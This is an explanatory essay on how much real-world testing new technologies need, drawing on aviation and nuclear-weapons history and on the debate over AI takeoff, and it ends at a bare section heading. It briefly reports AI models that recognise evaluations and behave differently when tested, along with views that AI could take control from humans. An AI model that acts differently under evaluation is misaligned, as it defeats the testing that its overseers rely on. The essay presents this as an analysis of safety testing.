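# Do Transformative Technologies Need Real-World Trial and Error Before Deployment?

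## What testing can show, and what the dispute is about

Trial and error means building or using something, seeing what fails, changing it and trying again. Engineers, doctors and regulators rely on it, but they also learn what they can in advance through calculation, simulation and laboratory tests of parts. Real-world testing, which means trying a technology under the conditions of its actual use, usually comes late because it costs the most and can hurt people. Engineers and doctors have long asked how much of it a technology needs before deployment, meaning before people use the technology outside the developer's test program.

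Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the dispute. Some people hold that nothing complex works, or is safe, until somebody has tried it, so AI can change the world no faster than the trials allow. Others hold that some systems must be right the first time, because a failure would leave nobody able to correct it. The disagreement has practical consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model on safety grounds. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) described a wider split in the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wanted AI development to slow down, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives". Whose position sounds reasonable depends a good deal on what one expects people to learn from using AI, and how soon.

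### Whether it works, and what harm it does

Performance testing checks whether and how well a design works, while safety testing checks what harm a working design can do. The two are easy to confuse because the same trial can serve both purposes, but a technology may need a lot of one and hardly any of the other.

Leaded gasoline is the standard example of a technology whose benefit is easier to test than its harm. A short run on a test engine was enough to confirm that the additive made engines run more smoothly. But as the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), a test would have had to run for decades and on a large scale to reveal the harm, which eventually came to light through the fuel's use around the world. Physicians in the 1920s already knew that lead was poisonous, so Wentworth overstates a little when he calls the harm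 nonobvious, but engine trials could not show how much damage small doses would do across a whole population. A cake recipe is the reverse case, since the cook has to bake it to find out whether it rises but already knows that the ingredients are safe to eat.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows the same separation within one AI model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model was less likely than its predecessors to give up on a task but fell short on staying within its permissions. Jain described a trade-off between the two.

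### From calculation to full use

Developers have a range of substitutes for full use that go beyond pure reasoning, each more realistic than the one before and usually more expensive. Suppose a small company has designed a new bicycle brake.

Theory requires the fewest resources. The designer can calculate a stopping distance from the rider's weight, the speed and the friction of the pad. The calculation leaves out anything the designer did not know or think of, such as the effect of wet leaves on the rim. A simulation runs the same equations through thousands of slopes, speeds and riders, and may reveal bad combinations that nobody would have found by hand. But it still relies on the designer's assumptions, so if the friction figure for wet rims is wrong, every run will contain the same error.

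Tests of individual parts use real materials. A machine presses a brake pad against a spinning rim until the pad wears out. This test misses interactions with the rest of the bicycle, such as heat travelling from the pad through the rim into the tire. A prototype puts the parts together on a complete bicycle, but the bicycle is new, the rider is skilled, and the mechanic who built it is nearby.

A limited field trial, with fifty couriers over one winter, exposes the brake to bad weather and neglect. But fifty couriers will probably never encounter a fault that affects one brake in ten thousand, and one winter is too short to reveal corrosion in the fifth year. In a staged release, the company first sells to a few users or for low-stakes uses, then expands sales as results come in. This is real use, so it leaves out fewer real-world conditions than the other tests. However, early buyers suffer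 any harm, and some effects, such as citywide lead poisoning from leaded fuel, appear only once nearly everyone has the product.

Government agencies have turned this progression into an official scale of nine "technology readiness levels". In *Appendix VIII: Technology Readiness Levels*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines level 1 as research on the basic concept, places laboratory demonstrations at around level 4, and reserves level 9 for technology in a product that has operated successfully in its intended environment. Calculation still matters at level 8, where developers must produce documented test results that verify their analytical predictions, according to the definitions in the National Research Council's *Appendix D* (2008). Trials at that level therefore check the theory as well as the hardware. The scale measures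 readiness to perform rather than harm, so leaded gasoline would have reached level 9 soon after it went on sale.

AI companies use the upper part of the range too. In June 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of vetted partners, at the US government's request, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* (2026). A month later, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an OpenAI model for long-running tasks whose limited use inside the company produced failures that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access. The company took the episode as support for its policy of releasing models step by step, but it could equally be read as a warning about the evaluations OpenAI would otherwise have relied on.

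### When trial and error teaches

Wentworth describes trial and error as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. The loop can fail at several points, and each possible failure suggests a condition that learning requires.

For testing to help, people have to see the failure. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. In another of Wentworth's examples, nobody thinks to look for the problem. Someone builds a cheap fusion generator in a garage, finds that it powers the house as promised, and shares the plans without ever wondering whether the design converts easily into a bomb. Powering the house for longer would not answer that question.

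Somebody also has to survive the failure with the means to try again. This condition is at issue in discussions of a "first critical try", the first time an AI is in a position to overpower humanity. The failure also has to appear before the design has spread too far to recall, which did not happen with leaded gasoline. Investigators then have to trace the failure to a cause, or they will not know what to change. These conditions are hard to meet even for one firm with one product, and social scientists have asked when whole societies can meet them.

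Finally, the trial has to resemble real use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate when the company validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor explain that one of the tool's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. That input partly revealed the diagnosis in past records, but in actual use the tool had to warn physicians before they prescribed anything. In this case, at least, investigators could find the cause, and a developer who knows it can remove the input.

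Narayanan and Kapoor give the simpler example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns.

The International AI Safety Report (2026), the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some recent AI models can distinguish an evaluation from actual deployment and can change their behavior accordingly. Brakes and bridges do not present this difficulty, because they work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. The report also describes a broader "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on standard tests do not, by themselves, reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

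### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the trials are realistic and nothing goes wrong in any of them. A short calculation gives the most we can conclude from those trials alone.

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, and suppose that the n trials are independent and all share the same p. Each trial then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A large p would make an unbroken run of successes very lucky. By convention, statisticians draw the line at luck of one in twenty, and look for the value of p at which a clean record would be exactly that lucky:

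(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So −np ≈ −3, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published the rule in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

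Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, gives the example of a proofreader who finds no errors in 20 pages. The rule puts the share of faulty pages below 3/20, or 15%. Solving the equation exactly gives 13.9%, so the rule is slightly off for so few trials, and Eypasch and colleagues advise using it only for n above 30. With either figure, 20 clean pages are compatible with an error on one page in eight. If all fifty of the brake company's couriers get through the winter, that shows only that fewer than about 6 brakes in 100 fail in such a winter. To show a failure rate below one in ten thousand, the company would need to test 30,000 brakes with no failures.

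The 95% means that a failure rate of 3/n or higher would produce a clean record at most one time in twenty, not that the brake is 95% likely to be safe. The 3/n figure is a cautious ceiling, well above most people's best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such ceilings compounds the caution. Ten components with 300 clean trials each have ceilings of 1%, and adding these up suggests that the system might fail one time in ten, which is far more pessimistic than the evidence warrants.

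*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and argues that analysts should include everything they already know about the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That knowledge can include theory. A designer who understands why the brake holds has good reason to believe its failure rate is far below 3/n. Much of the argument between people who trust calculation and people who trust trials is about how much weight such understanding deserves.

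Changing the design complicates the tally. One reader of Cook's post asked whether three hundred clean pages after an error on a book's first page could count as a separate run. They could if something had changed after page one, such as the typesetter, but not if the reader had picked them out because they were clean. Trial and error changes the design after every failure, so strictly speaking only the trials since the last change count in full. A product whose developer alters it every month therefore never builds up a long record.

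The rule fails when the trials do not resemble later use, because its derivation assumed the same p in testing and in use. Three thousand clean stops on dry roads put the dry-road failure rate below one in a thousand but put no limit on the wet-road rate. More trials of the same kind do not help. Epic could have validated its sepsis tool on a million more past records, and each would have contained the same telltale entry about antibiotics. The trials can also fail to be independent. A thousand copies of one program share its flaws, so running all of them on similar tasks gives much less than a thousand trials' worth of evidence.

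### Three positions on AI

AI may become more capable after its trials, so its later use may differ from them. People disagree about how large and how sudden that difference will be. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

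Skeptics hold that the need for real-world trials will slow AI's effects, however quickly the underlying methods improve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades, reject fast takeoff, and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

Gradualists expect slightly weaker versions to come before powerful AI, so that people can learn from each one in time for the next. OpenAI takes this view in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which describes the first artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI gives this as its reason for releasing AI in stages, which it calls "iterative deployment".

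On the fast-takeoff view, AI may go from controllable to uncontrollable too abruptly for people to learn by trial and error along the way. In Wentworth's summary of the idea, the first system to make that jump would need to be designed correctly on the first try.

These labels describe beliefs about learning and are poor guides to how worried people are or how important they think AI will be. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that "we're not AI skeptics" and compared AI's likely importance to electricity's. His skepticism is about speed. Gradualists can be worried too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on the fast-takeoff side, asked in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* what OpenAI meant by "continuous" progress. The answer matters because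 progress can be continuous and still very fast.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and for years a leading gradualist, now sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years, according to his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. If each round of releasing a system, finding its faults and fixing them takes six months, a one-year takeoff allows only two rounds, compared with twenty in a ten-year takeoff.

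## Aircraft: from the Wright brothers to certification

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, went from a kite in 1899 to a practical airplane in 1905. They recorded what they expected of each machine and what it did, so we can check their predictions one at a time. Nearly all of their work was performance testing. Safety testing became the harder task later, when airliners flew well enough for the public to depend on them.

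In Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, a collection of the brothers' own accounts, Wilbur sorts the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering. In 1901 he believed that other people had largely dealt with wings and power, but not with balancing and steering. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer and the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, had steered by swinging his body beneath the wings. He died in 1896 after his glider stalled, when its wings suddenly lost most of their lift. The Wrights estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. They wanted a better method of control and much more practice.

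### A kite and two disappointing gliders

According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, Wilbur got the idea for this method in July 1899, while talking to a customer and idly twisting a cardboard inner tube box. He noticed that the two ends took different angles while the top and bottom stayed parallel. A pair of wings twisted the same way would lift more on one side than the other, which would roll the machine. He built a biplane kite five feet across, with cords to twist its wings, and it rolled promptly when he pulled them.

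In 1900 the Wright brothers built a full-size glider. According to Lilienthal's published tables, it should have carried a man in a wind of 21 miles per hour with its wings tilted 3 degrees to the wind. It needed about 25 miles per hour and a tilt of nearly 20 degrees. Such winds were rare, so the brothers got about two minutes of gliding instead of the hours they had planned. For 1901 they deepened the curve of the wings to match Lilienthal's and nearly doubled their area, but the new glider fell even further short of its predicted performance.

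The equation they used, which NASA sets out in its teaching pages on the Wrights, was

L = k × V² × A × c

Here L is the lift in pounds, V the speed of the air in miles per hour and A the wing area in square feet. The Smeaton coefficient, k, is the pressure of a one-mile-per-hour wind on a flat plate of one square foot that faces it squarely. The last term, c, is the lift of the actual wing as a fraction of the force on such a plate. Engineers had used 0.005 for k since the eighteenth century, and Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for c at 3 degrees. For the 1901 glider, with 308 square feet of wing in a 17-mile-per-hour wind, the equation gives

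0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

The glider and its pilot weighed 240 pounds, so the calculated lift was just enough. At Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the same wind would not hold up even the empty 100-pound glider at that angle. Wilbur put the real lift at "scarcely one-third of the calculated amount".

The brothers calculated a value of 0.0033 for k from their own measurements, very close to the modern value of 0.00326. Using that value cuts the predicted lift by 34%, to about 160 pounds, which accounts for roughly half of the shortfall. Wilbur had two other substantial corrections. The instrument that measured the wind read nearly 15% too high, so the wind speed was just under 15 miles per hour rather than 17, which lowers the predicted lift to about 121 pounds. Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50% higher than the brothers' later measurements, and correcting it lowers the predicted lift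 to about 81 pounds, a third of the original figure.

The match is probably a little lucky, since these corrections were rough and Wilbur listed a fourth, smaller loss from stacking one wing above another. But it shows that the calculation was so far off because all of the errors were in the same direction and the equation multiplied them.

### Finding the error on the ground

Trials of the whole glider could show that it produced less lift than expected, but not why. The brothers first suspected that air was leaking through the cloth, so they made two small test surfaces, sealed one, and found no difference. To check Lilienthal's numbers, they mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel laid on its side, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle, and rode hard through Dayton. According to Lilienthal's table, the forces on the wing and the plate should have balanced. The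 wheel turned, so something was wrong, but the method was too crude to measure the discrepancy.

The Wrights next built a wind tunnel, a six-foot wooden box with a fan at one end and balances inside made from bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades. In late 1901 they tested as many as 200 miniature wings, then studied a few dozen closely. According to NASA, in the later runs they changed only one feature at a time. This let them separate effects that had been mixed together in every full-size glider.

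One result looked absurd because a square plate was under more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, contrary to all earlier measurements. The brothers worked out that if this were true, a weather vane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other would not point straight into the wind. They built one, and it swung aside as predicted. A second, very cheap trial had confirmed a theory that came from the first.

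The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* reports that the wind tunnel tests surprised the brothers by showing that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct for the wings he had used. The brothers had applied his figures to wings with different proportions, which caused much of the failure of 1901. They corrected this error through three months of work in a bicycle shop, without flying, so the failure is weaker evidence against calculation than it first seems.

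### Control had to be learned in the air

The 1901 glider had a second fault that no wind tunnel of the time would have revealed. When Wilbur twisted the wings to begin a turn, the glider started to turn as expected and then swung the other way. The wing with the steeper angle produced more lift, but it also met more resistance and slowed down, and it lost more lift from the drop in speed than it had gained from the angle. Tests on a rope had given the opposite impression, because one wing of a tethered glider cannot slow down in this way. This confirmed what Wilbur had written of the 1900 kite trials, that such testing is "never wholly convincing" until gliding confirms it.

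For 1902 the brothers designed long, narrow wings from their own data, which solved the lift problem, and added a fixed vertical tail to stop the swing. The tail helped at first, but when the glider began to slide sideways, the tail made things worse and the glider spiraled into the sand, which the brothers called "well-digging". Orville proposed a movable tail, and Wilbur suggested connecting it to the wing-twisting cables so that the pilot would not have another lever to think about. With that change the glider turned smoothly, and they made several hundred more glides, for a total of nearly 1,000 that season.

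The Wrights could make so many mistakes safely because they made them a few feet above soft sand. When Orville crashed in September 1902, he ended up in a heap of cloth and sticks without a scratch. The brothers had also put a small wing in front, whereas most designers put a tail at the back. This let the machine settle flat after a stall instead of diving as Lilienthal's had. Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew* explains that the front wing also made all their machines inherently unstable, a problem nobody understood until the theory was developed much later. The pilot had to correct the machine constantly, and the Wrights learned to do this through practice, since they could not have calculated how it would behave.

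### Propellers from theory, and shafts that broke

For the powered machine of 1903, the brothers relied much more on calculation. They had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but found that shipbuilders had only rules of thumb after a century of using them. They were also not in a position to run a long series of experiments. So they treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, applied their wind-tunnel tables, and argued for months, sometimes convincing each other and switching sides. By their measure, the first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved.

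The Wright brothers also used small ground tests to answer other questions. Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised them, warned that the drive chains might waste 20% of the power, while the brothers had allowed for a 5% loss. They hung bags of sand from a chain over a sprocket, measured the extra weight needed to move it, and again found a loss of 5%.

Other predictions failed. The hollow steel propeller shafts were several times stronger than a steady load required, but they cracked because the engine delivered its power in jolts. Orville replaced them with thinner, solid shafts that had some spring. The machine was also more than 75 pounds heavier than planned, but the propellers gave over 50% more thrust than the brothers had expected. As Invention & Technology points out, these two wrong estimates cancelled each other. The propeller theory led to an excellent design, but it did not predict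 the thrust accurately.

On December 17, 1903, Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds. People often cite this flight when arguing that the first version of a powerful technology will be weak. Wilbur's best flight that day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Mississippi State University's *Doing It Wright* holds that there was "no guesswork" in these trials, because the brothers had already tested the engine, propellers and wings separately. That is nearly fair as a description of taking off and flying straight. But the front rudder was so sensitive that the machine darted up and down, and when the brothers began flying in circles in 1904, it sometimes rolled over no matter what the pilot did. In 1905 one flight went through the branches of a thorn tree. The brothers did not fully fix these control problems until the end of September 1905, almost two years after the first flight. Within days they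 were staying up for more than half an hour.

### Langley's leap from model to man

Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had far more money and a much better engine than the Wright brothers. In May 1896 his Aerodrome No. 5, an unpiloted 25-pound steam-powered model, flew about 3,300 feet over the Potomac River and landed gently on the water. The War Department then paid for a version that could carry a person, which Langley built chiefly by enlarging the model. He launched it from a houseboat on October 7 and December 8, 1903, with his assistant Charles Manly aboard, and both times it fell into the river.

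Peter Jakab, a curator quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, blames the enlargement. If a designer makes every dimension of an aircraft four times as large, the wings have sixteen times the area but the aircraft weighs sixty-four times as much, so each square foot of wing must carry four times the load. A frame that was strong enough at the original size fails at the larger one. The Wrights had met a version of this problem as boys, when they built toy helicopters and found that the bigger ones flew worse.

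The Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* suggests another explanation, recording that the machine fouled its launcher on both occasions. If that caused the failures, the two trials reveal little about whether it could have flown. Structural weakness and a bad launch may both have contributed. Even after a clean launch, Manly would have been flying an aircraft with poor controls and no earlier glides to learn from. Before putting a man aboard, Langley had flown a model successfully without a pilot, but this tested lift and power, which he already understood, and hardly tested steering.

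### The Comet and a test that strengthened the specimen

Fifty years later, designers could predict lift and control well. The British de Havilland Comet, which became the first jet airliner in 1952, flew as its makers intended. Then one broke up near the island of Elba in January 1954 and another near Naples in April, killing 56 people in total.

The Comet flew high, so its cabin had to hold air at much more than the outside pressure, and it swelled slightly on each flight and relaxed on each descent. Repeated loads like this can grow cracks in metal even when no single load comes close to breaking it, a process called metal fatigue. De Havilland knew about the danger but doubted that anyone could calculate the stresses around windows accurately, so it relied on tests, in which a section of cabin survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurized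 flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

The difference arose because de Havilland had earlier tested the same section for static strength, pumping it up to twice its working pressure. That overload stretched the metal slightly at the most highly stressed points, such as the corners of the windows. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those points, which slowed the growth of cracks. The cabins of production aircraft never received such a strong overload, so the test section was much more resistant to fatigue than any Comet carrying passengers.

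After the Elba crash, the airline withdrew its Comets and engineers made dozens of modifications against every cause they could think of. The aircraft went back into service in March with the actual cause still unknown, and the second crash came about two weeks later.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research center at Farnborough, then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to simulate flights, while jacks flexed the wings. Water hardly compresses, so a burst would release little energy and preserve the evidence. The fuselage had already made about 1,230 real flights, and after roughly 1,830 simulated ones the cabin split from the corner of an opening in its side. The measured stress at the window corners reached about 70% of the metal's breaking strength, far higher than de Havilland had assumed. Wreckage recovered from the sea off Elba also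 showed fatigue.

The water tank simulated years of use in a few weeks on the ground, so de Havilland could have found the Comet's fatigue problem with the same test before the aircraft carried any passengers. But the test would have required a cabin representative of the production aircraft, and the company had no reason to suspect that its own test cabin was not.

### The 737 MAX and the people in the cockpit

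Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that would push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The first version could move the tail by 0.6 degrees and required two kinds of measurement to activate. During flight tests in 2016, pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed, close to a stall. Boeing therefore let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly, based on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

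Flight testing thus revealed a performance problem, but the change made to fix it created the hazard. Boeing did not thoroughly redo its safety assessment for the stronger version of MCAS, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

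Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would cope if the tail moved by mistake. But US accident investigators reported in September 2019 that the company had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. That failure also shook the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings at the same time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. Its test pilots knew what was coming, but the Lion Air crew had not heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the manual.

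The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX should have been enough to ground the aircraft. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After a second MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. The revised software compares two sensors and can act only once each time the nose rises too far.

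### How much simulation has replaced

Test flights alone could not have certified the MAX or any other airliner. Under US guidance, a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving this through test flights would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is more than all the world's airliners fly in several decades. A test program of 5,000 hours without one shows only that the rate is below about one in 1,700 hours.

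Engineers bridge the gap by calculation. Suppose a system becomes dangerous only if two sensors fail at once. If each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. This calculation is valid only if its assumptions are correct. MCAS relied on one sensor, so there was no second failure probability to multiply by. The inputs can also be wrong. Boeing had estimated that the 787's lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but two of them failed in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours.

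Computer simulation has replaced much of the physical testing of aircraft performance. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 some 25 years later, because engineers had already used airflow simulations to rule out poor designs. The 787 still spent about 15,000 hours in wind tunnels. The simulations are most reliable for smooth flow at cruising speed. Near a stall, the air breaks into eddies too fine to compute in full, so engineers have to approximate them, and certification has to cover those conditions. Structural models also have limits. In 2009, a ground test that bent the 787's wings damaged the joint with the body in a way Boeing's models had not predicted, delaying the first flight by about six months.

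Regulators call the next step "certification by analysis", meaning that a manufacturer shows compliance by simulation instead of a physical test. At the start of 2026, they accepted it for individual requirements, but not for a whole new aircraft. The US rule on flight performance and handling allows either tests or "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing", and the European rule is equivalent. For structures, the US rule accepts analysis alone only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. In practice this favors modified versions of aircraft that have already flown, and items such as seats, for which a manufacturer can check its crash model against real crash tests. Neither the US nor the European regulator had certified a new large airliner without flight tests. Boeing's 777X first flew in January 2020 and was still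 in testing at the end of 2025. In August 2024 an inspection after a test flight found a broken titanium link between engine and wing, and Boeing then found cracks in the same part on other test aircraft.

Fatigue rules now include a form of staged release. The FAA may certify an airliner before its full-scale fatigue test is finished, but no aircraft in service may exceed half the number of flights that the test specimen has completed.

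The Wrights made a thousand glides, but much of the problem of building an aircraft could be solved without flying. Theory and a small wind tunnel were enough for lift and propellers. Strength and fatigue had to be tested on real hardware, but this could be done on the ground. Control had to be tested in flight because the air, the machine and the pilot affected one another in ways that nobody could yet describe in equations. Simulators that use data from earlier flights now do some of this testing. The 737 MAX failures also involved the interaction between machine and pilot, in a combination of events so rare that ordinary test flying would probably never have produced it. Someone had to think of that combination and then try it on pilots who did not know what was coming, and a simulator would have been good enough for that test.

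## Nuclear weapons: how far calculation replaced trials

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a technology that came out of calculation. On July 16, 1945, the United States set off the first nuclear explosive ever built, in the New Mexico desert, and it worked. By contrast, after Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, engineers improved on it by trial and error for 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits the efficiency of any steam engine. On the usual account, the bomb worked the first time because its theory came first, which is why people who expect sudden jumps in AI often cite it.

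That account is about half right. Theory showed that a bomb was possible, but it did not give designers the numbers they needed. One measurement in 1944 ruled out half of the original plan.

### The numbers that theory lacked

German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and within weeks physicists knew roughly how much energy each nucleus released. Whether a lump of uranium would explode also depended on other quantities, such as how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases and how likely each one is to split another. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, had to guess at that likelihood in 1940, and their estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need was dozens of times too small. The error was lucky for the project, because a bomb that small looked worth pursuing. Experimenters then measured these quantities with particle accelerators, and Chicago Pile-1,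 the first reactor, showed in December 1942 that a chain reaction could sustain itself.

Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory, at first planned a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb that would both work by using a gun to fire one piece of metal into another. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured the first reactor-made plutonium and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than earlier samples. Glenn Seaborg, who had helped discover plutonium, had warned that this might happen. In a plutonium gun, the neutrons would have started the chain reaction too early and made the bomb fizzle. Measurements on tiny samples thus revealed a problem that the laboratory might otherwise have discovered only when a bomb failed, and it abandoned the plutonium gun that July.

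The replacement was implosion, in which explosives on all sides squeeze the plutonium. The squeeze had to be very even, and nobody could calculate with confidence whether it would be, so teams fired many test shots with ordinary explosives and harmless metals in place of plutonium. On July 14, 1945, the last full rehearsal seemed to show that the real bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, worked through the night and showed by calculation that the rehearsal was misleading, because its instruments could not have distinguished a perfect implosion from a bad one.

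### Trinity and the design that skipped it

The test on July 16, code-named Trinity, was a performance test of the implosion bomb, and the people running it were unsure the bomb would work. The project had built a steel vessel weighing over 200 tons to save the plutonium if only the ordinary explosives went off, but the scientists decided not to use it. They held a betting pool on the size of the explosion. Norman Ramsey bet on zero, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, on the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, Bethe on 8,000 and Edward Teller on 45,000. The explosion was equivalent to about 21,000 tons. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, which he reportedly chose because it was the only number left.

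The bomb worked on the first attempt, but its designers could not predict how well it would work or be sure that it would work at all. Statistically, one success is very weak evidence of reliability, since it rules out only failure rates above 95%. The Trinity test persuaded physicists because the explosion fitted a theory they already had good reasons to believe. Three weeks later, the United States dropped a bomb of the same design on Nagasaki.

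The uranium bomb kept the gun design, and the United States used it on Hiroshima on August 6 without a full test. There was only enough uranium of the right kind for one bomb, and a test would have used it up. The physicists also had much less to worry about, because they had fired the gun many times with ordinary uranium and had measured chain reactions in assemblies that stopped just short of exploding. The bomb worked, and it killed at least 70,000 people. For this design, calculation and laboratory work could replace a full trial.

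The bomb's simple design made it reliable but also dangerous to handle. This danger was clear without a safety test. William Parsons, the officer in charge of the bomb on the flight, loaded the gun's explosive charge only after takeoff because he feared that a crash would set off a nuclear explosion at the American base.

### Could an explosion ignite the air?

In 1942 Teller, who later helped invent the hydrogen bomb, raised a danger that no trial could safely check. A nuclear explosion is hot enough to make light nuclei fuse. If nitrogen nuclei in the air fused and released enough energy to make their neighbors fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* relates that Teller's calculations suggested this could happen, and that he took them to Bethe and others. Bethe quickly dismissed the idea. Arthur Compton,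 one of the project's leaders, took it more seriously and reportedly told Oppenheimer that even a slight chance of this catastrophe would be reason to stop work. By the time of Trinity, physicists knew that ignition was impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would wipe out life on Earth.

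Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in August 1946, a year after Trinity, in the Los Alamos report LA-602. Hot nitrogen gains energy when its nuclei fuse. It loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. The three physicists compared the two rates in a "safety factor":

S = energy lost ÷ energy released

The reaction can spread only if S falls below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain. For example, they assumed that the nuclei fused practically every time they touched. Even so, S stayed above 1 at every temperature, with a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. By their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium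 or plutonium, compared with about two pounds in the Trinity bomb. In such a large volume of hot air, the radiation would also gain extra energy from the electrons as it escaped, cooling the air even faster.

Trial and error can't settle a question like this, because nobody would survive a failed trial to correct the theory. A record without disasters is also weaker evidence than usual, because only people whose planet survived can look back at one. And each harmless explosion is evidence only about bombs of similar size and heat. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts at Trinity.

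LA-602 ends less confidently than its retellings do. It leaves open a distant possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and it recommends further work because the argument is complex and has little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain.

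### Castle Bravo

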